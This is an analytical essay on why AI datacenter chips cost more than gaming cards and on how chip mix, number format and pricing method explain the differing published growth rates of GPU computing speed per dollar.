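*Report on frontier model training* (Edelman, 2023) argued that AI chips are expensive largely because of their memory and communication capabilities. Its comparison of the A100, H100 and RTX 4090 found that memory size, memory bandwidth and link speed tracked price much better than processing power did. The report also acknowledged that Nvidia's near-monopoly plausibly explained some of the difference.

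A commenter on the report disagreed, arguing that the gap between the A100 or H100 and the RTX 4090 came mostly from price discrimination and that manufacturing costs differed little. Edelman replied that Nvidia's markup was probably very high, but that removing it would shrink the gap without closing it. Edelman roughly guessed margins of 75–80% for the H100 and 40–50% for gaming cards. With an 80% margin on a $24,000 H100 and a 40% margin on a $1,599 RTX 4090, the production costs would be about $4,800 and $960. The H100 would then cost 5 times as much to make, but Edelman counted it as only about 3 times as fast.

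That speed ratio uses the RTX 4090's original FP8 figure, which Nvidia later halved. With the later figure, the H100 is 6 times as fast as the RTX 4090, the same ratio as in tensor FP16. Using Edelman's cost guesses, the H100 then offers about 20% more tensor speed per dollar of production cost.

The result depends on the margins guessed for each card. With a 75% margin on the H100 and 50% on the RTX 4090, the gaming card is still ahead by a factor of 1.25. The gaming margin is less certain, partly because the card's assembler and retailer also take a share of the $1,599. In FP32, the RTX 4090 keeps its advantage even at production cost.

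Both sides of the exchange were partly right. As Edelman argued, AI companies will pay so much for an H100 because of its memory and fast links, which is why price tracks those features. But Nvidia charges far more for these features than they cost to make, so the commenter's view fits the production costs better. "Price discrimination" is a slightly loose term for the H100, which really is a different product, but it fits the RTX 6000 Ada more closely.

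Edelman also suggested that margins were high because demand had outrun supply. A shortage can raise prices even if the seller isn't trying to charge two groups of buyers different prices. Edelman guessed that growing supply and competition might bring prices down within a few years. The H100 price in Epoch AI's data fell by 13% between 2023 and 2025, but Nvidia's overall margin has stayed high.

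### Nvidia's accounts

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had a gross margin of 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Datacenter products brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, so their margin must have been between 73% and 81%, whatever Nvidia earned on everything else. These figures barely narrow the possible range for the margin on gaming cards.

The datacenter range is a little lower than the estimates for single chips. Epoch AI expects this, because Nvidia sells most of its current chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins.

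*Segment Information*, in Nvidia's annual report, gives operating income for the two businesses, which allows a rough comparison. Operating income is what remains after production and most engineering costs.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Compute & Networking: operating income as a share of revenue | Graphics: operating income as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 67.5% | 43.2% |
| 2025 | 71.3% | 35.5% |
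| 2026 | 67.3% | 40.8% |

The first row covers most of 2023, when the H100 cost about $30,000. If the H100 and RTX 4090 had earned the margins in that row, removing them would reduce the tensor FP16 gap from 3.1 to 1.8. That is a smaller reduction than the one estimated from production costs, but the segments are a poor match for the two chips. Graphics includes workstation cards such as the RTX 6000 Ada, which probably raise the segment's margin above that of GeForce cards alone. Compute & Networking includes network equipment and car computers. Nvidia also uses its own method to divide shared costs between the segments.

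Nvidia's newer accounts are less useful for this purpose. Since early 2026, Nvidia has combined gaming with its workstation, car and other smaller businesses under the name "Edge Computing" (Our World in Data, 2026). It also did not disclose how many of its newest datacenter systems, Vera Rubin, it shipped or their average price, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026).

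### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own datacenters. They pay a manufacturing partner's costs and margin, but no margin to Nvidia. Epoch AI uses these procurement costs as the chips' prices, which shows roughly what datacenter hardware costs without a large margin for the designer.

Epoch AI measures performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Amazon's Trainium2 provides 4.4 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at $26,000, and Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times as much. An H100 sold at cost, with a margin of 80% removed, would fall between them at 5 times. The RTX 4090 at its launch price provides only about 2.7 times as much as the $26,000 H100, using its tensor FP16 speed with FP32 accumulation.

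Datacenter chips can therefore offer more tensor speed per dollar than a gaming card when the buyer pays close to the cost of making them. Part of the TPU v6e and Trainium2's lead over the H100 comes from being about two years newer. The TPU v6e also has only 32 GB of memory, which keeps its cost down, but Trainium2 has 96 GB, more than the H100. Epoch AI warns that using procurement costs makes both chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer, who would probably have to pay more.

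### The GeForce driver licence

Nvidia also restricts where customers may use gaming cards. Around the beginning of 2018, it added a clause to the licence for the GeForce driver, the software that lets a computer use the card. Under the clause, the driver "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, such as cryptocurrency mining. The clause did not appear in a copy of the licence dated December 31, 2017, according to The Register's *Nvidia: Using cheap GeForce, Titan GPUs in servers?* (2018), and its wording was unchanged in July 2026. The licence also forbids customers to provide commercial hosting services with the driver.

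The licence applies only to the software and states that it does not cover Nvidia's sale of the hardware, so an owner may put a GeForce card in any building. But The Register noted that the card is of little use for AI without Nvidia's driver. A customer who breaks the licence terms automatically loses the right to use that driver.

Nvidia said it had never designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded server racks. Its datacenter cards came with technical support, a guaranteed supply and a three-year warranty for such work. But DatacenterDynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy the more expensive cards. At the time, a V100 cost over $9,000 and a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699. A technician at an academic medical research facility told The Register that much of the data there didn't need the V100's high-precision arithmetic, and called the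 change "shocking" and "sneaky".

The blockchain exception weakens Nvidia's explanation, because cryptocurrency miners also run many cards close together day and night. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggested that Nvidia may have been happy to take short-term sales of gaming cards to miners because many people thought cryptocurrency was in a bubble. In AI, it had a long-term interest in selling expensive chips. Nvidia's technical point still has some merit, given how gaming cards are cooled.

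The licence doesn't define a datacenter. In 2018, an Nvidia spokesperson described one as typically a larger deployment, often in racks of several servers, that gives many users access to always-on GPUs. Nvidia said it did not intend to prohibit smaller-scale research, but the 2026 licence has no exception for research. The company said it would work with each user who violated the licence to understand the reasons and find a solution, and it directed anyone whose use might be unlicensed to its enterprise sales team.

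Many AI developers use GeForce cards in servers anyway. Sun and colleagues used them in a training cluster, and Doubleword rented RTX 4090s, as did Luo, Gao and colleagues. Some of the cards' owners may have had Nvidia's permission. TechPowerUp reported in *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* that Chinese factories rebuilt the cards into a shape better suited to AI work. Chinese buyers had an additional reason to use GeForce cards, because US export rules kept them from buying Nvidia's best datacenter chips.

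The V100 already cost about 13 times as much as the GTX 1080 Ti when Nvidia introduced the clause, so the clause can't have created the price difference. It may help preserve the difference by discouraging companies from switching to the cheaper cards. Edelman doubted that it would deter a buyer who was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Such a buyer would have good reason to choose datacenter chips anyway, for their fast links. The clause probably matters more to server makers and cloud companies that could profit from offering GeForce cards openly, because they depend on Nvidia for datacenter chips.

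## How does the choice of chips change estimates of hardware progress?

Researchers use FLOP/s per dollar to estimate how fast AI hardware is improving, and their published estimates range from doubling every 1.5 years to doubling every 5 years. Part of the difference comes from whether a study counts gaming cards, datacenter chips or both, but the choice of number format and price data matters at least as much.

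### How a changing mix distorts growth

A constant gap in speed per dollar between gaming cards and datacenter chips changes the level of the trend line but not its slope. For example, if gaming cards always provide ten times as much speed per dollar and both groups improve by 30% a year, a study of either group, or of a mix in fixed proportions, will find 30% annual growth.

A changing mix does affect the slope. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies speed per dollar by 13.8. If a sample contains only gaming cards at the start and only datacenter chips at the end, it gains that factor of 13.8 but loses the factor of 10. Speed per dollar then seems to rise only 1.38-fold, or about 3% a year:

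Tenfold gap: 1.30 ÷ 10^(1/10) = 1.033

Threefold gap: 1.30 ÷ 3^(1/10) = 1.165

If every chip line's speed per dollar improves by 30% a year and a sample moves from gaming cards to datacenter chips over ten years, a threefold gap lowers the measured growth to about 16.5% a year. With a gap of 23, the FP32 figure for the RTX 4090 and H100, speed per dollar would seem to fall by 5% a year. If the sample instead moves from datacenter chips to gaming cards, a threefold gap raises the measured growth to 45%. The same gap distorts growth less over longer periods. Over twenty years, a tenfold gap lowers the measured growth from 30% to 16%.

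If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, a threefold gap is equivalent to 2.1 × log₂(3) = 3.3 years of progress, and a 23-fold gap to 9.5 years. A forecaster who used gaming-card prices to predict when a training run on datacenter chips would become affordable could therefore be more than three years too early for tensor FP16 and more than nine years too early for FP32.

The gap itself has widened in FP32. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, FP32 speed per dollar rose 2.2-fold at launch prices. From the A100 to the B200, it rose by only about 4%. In tensor FP16, the gaming and datacenter lines improved by similar amounts, 2.2-fold and 1.9-fold. So in FP32, the type of chip can change the measured growth rate even if the mix of gaming and datacenter chips stays the same.

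### The cheapest FLOP/s on the market

In 2017, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated how fast the best available FP32 speed per dollar was improving. Using peak speeds and recommended launch prices from Wikipedia's lists of GeForce and Radeon cards and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, it found that speed per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubled every 3 to 4.8 years. It also checked archived price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking site, and found a tenfold rise every 12 years.

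The chip with the lowest price per FLOP/s in FP32 is almost always a gaming card. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* put the cheapest GPUs of November 2017 at $0.03 per billion FLOP/s. At its 2023 price, the H100 cost $0.45 per billion, 15 times as much, so it would not have come close to setting a record low.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used retail prices as well as launch prices. It took 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark and removed the cheapest 5% in each short period to exclude brief discounts on a few cards. It then fitted a trend through the lowest remaining prices per FLOP/s. At the start of this series, in 2011, a gaming card had the lowest price per FLOP/s. It was the Radeon HD 5850, which had fallen from $259 at launch to $184.90.

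The price of FP32 speed fell tenfold in about 17 years (95% confidence interval 16.3 to 18.1). The same drop took about 10 years (8.8 to 11) for ordinary FP16 operations and about 4.5 years (4 to 5.2) for FP16 multiply-add operations, the kind that tensor cores do.

The type of operation therefore changed the result more than threefold, even though the prices came from the same shops. The fastest trend is also the least likely to last, because it covers only five years and some of the first GPUs with tensor cores cut the price of these operations by a factor of about 3 all at once.

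Based on launch prices, the price of FP32 computing fell tenfold in 12.5 years instead of 17. Different starting dates explain some of the difference. Launch prices also exclude later changes in retail prices. Discounts on older cards had already made computing cheaper in 2011, and retail prices rose in 2017 when cryptocurrency miners bought up cards.

### Averages across all GPUs

In 2022, Epoch AI fitted trends to 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, using prices and speeds combined from two earlier datasets. Every row of the table except the last uses FP32.

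| Group | GPUs | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| ML GPUs | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| "Top" GPUs | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| GPUs with an FP16 speed | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |

The "top" GPUs were those with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, not necessarily the fastest. This is close to what AI Impacts measured, and the price-performance of these GPUs also improved more slowly than the average for all GPUs. Epoch AI was sceptical of AI Impacts' much faster trend for multiply-add operations because the version based on launch prices used only nine data points.

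The ML GPUs seem to have improved faster than GPUs in general, but the confidence interval for their rate is wide and includes the general rate. Epoch AI suggested that AI labs had spent more on top GPUs over time, so the faster trend could reflect what labs bought rather than faster hardware progress. It considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the more reliable estimate.

The changing mix of chips also explains this difference. A small change in the mix would be enough, because the gap between the two rates compounds to a factor of only 1.7 over ten years. The newer chips that raised the trend were probably gaming cards such as the RTX 3090, since datacenter chips, though faster, have poor FP32 speed per dollar.

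One of the study's authors later commented that FP32 is "just not the right thing to look at in modern ML", because it ignores tensor cores and shorter number formats. The author said they already knew this in 2022 and should have emphasised it more. The result had made the author think computing was improving more slowly than people believed. In the later comment, the author said the true rate was probably faster than Moore's law, which Epoch AI had taken to mean a doubling every two years.

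Epoch AI's 2023 study found that FP32 price-performance doubled at similar rates for both groups of chips, every 2.1 years for ML GPUs and every 2.5 years for general ones. The ML estimate came from 33 chips and had a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. An FP32 trend leaves out the speedup from switching to tensor FP16, which averaged eightfold. That equals about seven years of progress in peak FP32 speed, which doubled every 2.3 years.

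### Datacenter chips only

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoided mixing gaming and datacenter chips by studying only Nvidia datacenter chips, from 2007 to 2025. They argued that gaming cards add variation related to graphics and displays, and that expensive chips are more likely to contain new designs. They found launch prices for 68 of the 102 chips and did not adjust them for inflation. Speed per dollar grew by 31% a year in FP32 and 41% in FP16, doubling about every 2.5 and 2.0 years respectively.

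They compared these results with Epoch AI's estimate of 30% a year in either format, and objected to Epoch AI's method. They argued that a varied sample gives rarely used chips too much influence on the trend, and that a separate trend for tensor cores doesn't account for how they compete with ordinary cores for space on the chip.

The first objection is a fair criticism of the 2022 and 2023 studies, but probably not of Epoch AI's 30% estimate in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. In its notes on price-performance, Epoch AI describes a comparison of leading datacenter GPUs, each priced at one eighth of an eight-GPU Nvidia server. Del Sozzo and colleagues' own trend also gives every chip with a known price the same weight, regardless of how many Nvidia sold.

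The second objection makes sense for a buyer, who will use whichever part of the chip is fastest. But it means that the "FP32" trend switches in 2020 to tensor cores running TF32, a shorter format with 19 bits. The fastest chips in the data reach 1,125 TFLOP/s in TF32, while the B200 reaches only 75 in true FP32. Spread over 18 years, that factor of 15 equals growth of about 16% a year. Without it, FP32 speed per dollar would have grown by closer to 13% a year than 31%.

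By this rough estimate, datacenter chips improved much more slowly in true FP32 than the 33% a year that Epoch AI found in 2022 for all GPUs. The two kinds of chip therefore improved at different rates, even though their headline figures are similar.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also criticised a price series by the economists Baily, Byrne and colleagues in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). The series used a database of laptop, desktop, workstation and datacenter GPUs, and counted only FP32 speed on ordinary cores. In it, the price of a given amount of speed fell by about 24% a year.

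Del Sozzo and colleagues stressed how much this differed from their own work. Baily and colleagues found that speed grew by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed grew by 51% and prices rose by 15%. But their estimates are much closer for speed per dollar. A 24% fall in price means a dollar buys 32% more (1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32). Baily and colleagues' separate figures for speed and price imply a little less, about 24%. Mixing GPU classes and leaving out tensor cores changed both the speed and price figures, but the changes largely cancelled out.

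### What the average dollar bought

In 2026, Epoch AI instead weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The data covers 24 datacenter chips and no gaming cards, and uses estimated purchase prices, adjusted for inflation. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). This is now the headline figure in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November.

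The changing mix of chips is part of what Epoch AI wanted to measure. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to the GB200 and GB300, which made up 79% of spending by the end of 2025. That switch counts as real progress if the aim is to measure what the average dollar bought.

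The series covers only three years, so its growth rate depends heavily on the timing of one new chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. The GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, which also works out to about 49% a year.

Google's and Amazon's chips have little effect on the growth rate, even though Epoch AI prices them close to cost, because they raise the level of the series in both the first and last quarters. With only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately, growth between those quarters is about 46% a year.

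The number format matters more. Epoch AI's measure, operations per second times bits, normally gives a chip about the same score in each format, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the GB300's GPU runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8. Epoch AI's figures appear to use the FP4 speed, which makes the chip's score about 1.55 times as high as it would be in FP8 or FP16. Removing that factor lowers growth between the first and last quarters from about 40% to 30% a year. Developers who train in 8 or 16 bits have therefore probably seen much slower progress than the headline rate.

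### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main results to yearly growth in speed per dollar.

| Series | Chips | Number format | Prices | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Cheapest GPUs on sale | FP32 | Retail | 15% | 5.1 years |
| AI Impacts, 2019 | Cheapest GPUs on sale | FP16 multiply-add | Retail | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | FP32 | From two earlier datasets | 33% | 2.5 years |
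| Baily and colleagues, 2025 | GPUs of all kinds | FP32 | From a GPU database | 24–32% | 2.5–3.2 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading datacenter GPUs | FP32 or FP16 | One eighth of a server | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia datacenter chips | FP32, later TF32 | Launch, not adjusted for inflation | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia datacenter chips | FP32, later FP16 | Launch, not adjusted for inflation | 41% | 2.0 years |
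| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 datacenter chips, weighted by spending | Operations times bits | Estimated purchase prices | 49% | 1.7 years |

The largest differences between these estimates come from the number format, especially whether a series includes the one-time jump to tensor cores. The split between gaming cards and datacenter chips can't explain most of the differences. The last four rows contain no gaming cards, yet they range from 30% to 49%. AI Impacts' two rows both track the cheapest GPUs on sale, yet one is 15% and the other is 58%.

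Adjusting for inflation accounts for a few percentage points of the difference between estimates. Epoch AI's 49% would be 45% without the adjustment, because older prices are higher in today's dollars. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year, adjusting for it would raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' 31% to about 35%. The estimates also cover different periods. Epoch AI's 2022 study ended before the H100 came out, while its 2026 series began just as the H100 was displacing older chips.

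### The Our World in Data chart

Our World in Data's popular chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still mixes gaming GPUs with datacenter accelerators. It uses Epoch AI's hardware data and includes gaming cards that developers have used to train major AI models. Speeds are in FP32, and prices are launch prices in 2024 dollars.

Ponce (2026), in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, redrew the chart with a line through the best value at each date. The data covers 51 GPUs from AMD, Huawei and Nvidia, released between June 2008 and December 2023. The line rises from about 500 million FLOP/s per dollar for the GeForce GTX 280 to over 50 billion for the Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Ponce labels only these two cards and the RTX 3090 on the line, and all three are gaming cards.

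That hundredfold rise is about 37% a year, but it describes the best gaming cards in FP32, a format that AI developers have largely moved away from. Ponce's subtitle says that the AI era "sharply accelerated the trajectory", although a note adds that the chart is not meant to show a causal link. Tensor cores, Nvidia's main change for AI, have no effect on these figures. The data also ends before the RTX 5090 and B200.

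Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) says that the computing speed per dollar of GPUs used for training doubles about every 2.5 years. That figure comes from Epoch AI's 2022 study, where it is the FP32 average for all GPUs. At that rate, speed per dollar improves 4-fold in five years, compared with almost 8-fold at the 1.7-year doubling time in Epoch AI's newer series.

### Which series to use

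Epoch AI's spending-weighted series is the best fit for estimating the cost of training frontier models, because it is based on the chips that large developers buy and estimates of what they pay. A forecast for training in 8 or 16 bits should use a rate below 49%, perhaps 30% to 40%. The series leaves out the cost of servers and electricity.

AI Impacts' method is better for estimating the price of the cheapest computing anyone can buy, provided it uses current retail prices and the number format the buyer needs. In the 2026 shortage, the RTX 5090 sells for $6,599. At that price, it offers a third less speed per dollar than the RTX 3090 did at its 2020 launch price, in both FP32 and tensor FP16. Using launch prices for both cards would instead show a 2.2-fold improvement.

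Del Sozzo and colleagues' series has an advantage for measuring long-run technical progress because it follows one maker's datacenter chips for 18 years. But any measure per dollar also depends on profit margins. If a maker's gross margin rises from 60% to 75%, the price of a chip that costs the same to make goes up by 60%, and speed per dollar falls even though the technology hasn't changed. Speed per watt doesn't depend on margins. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it grew by 55% a year in FP16 for the fastest chips, although that figure includes the one-time gains from shorter formats and tensor cores.
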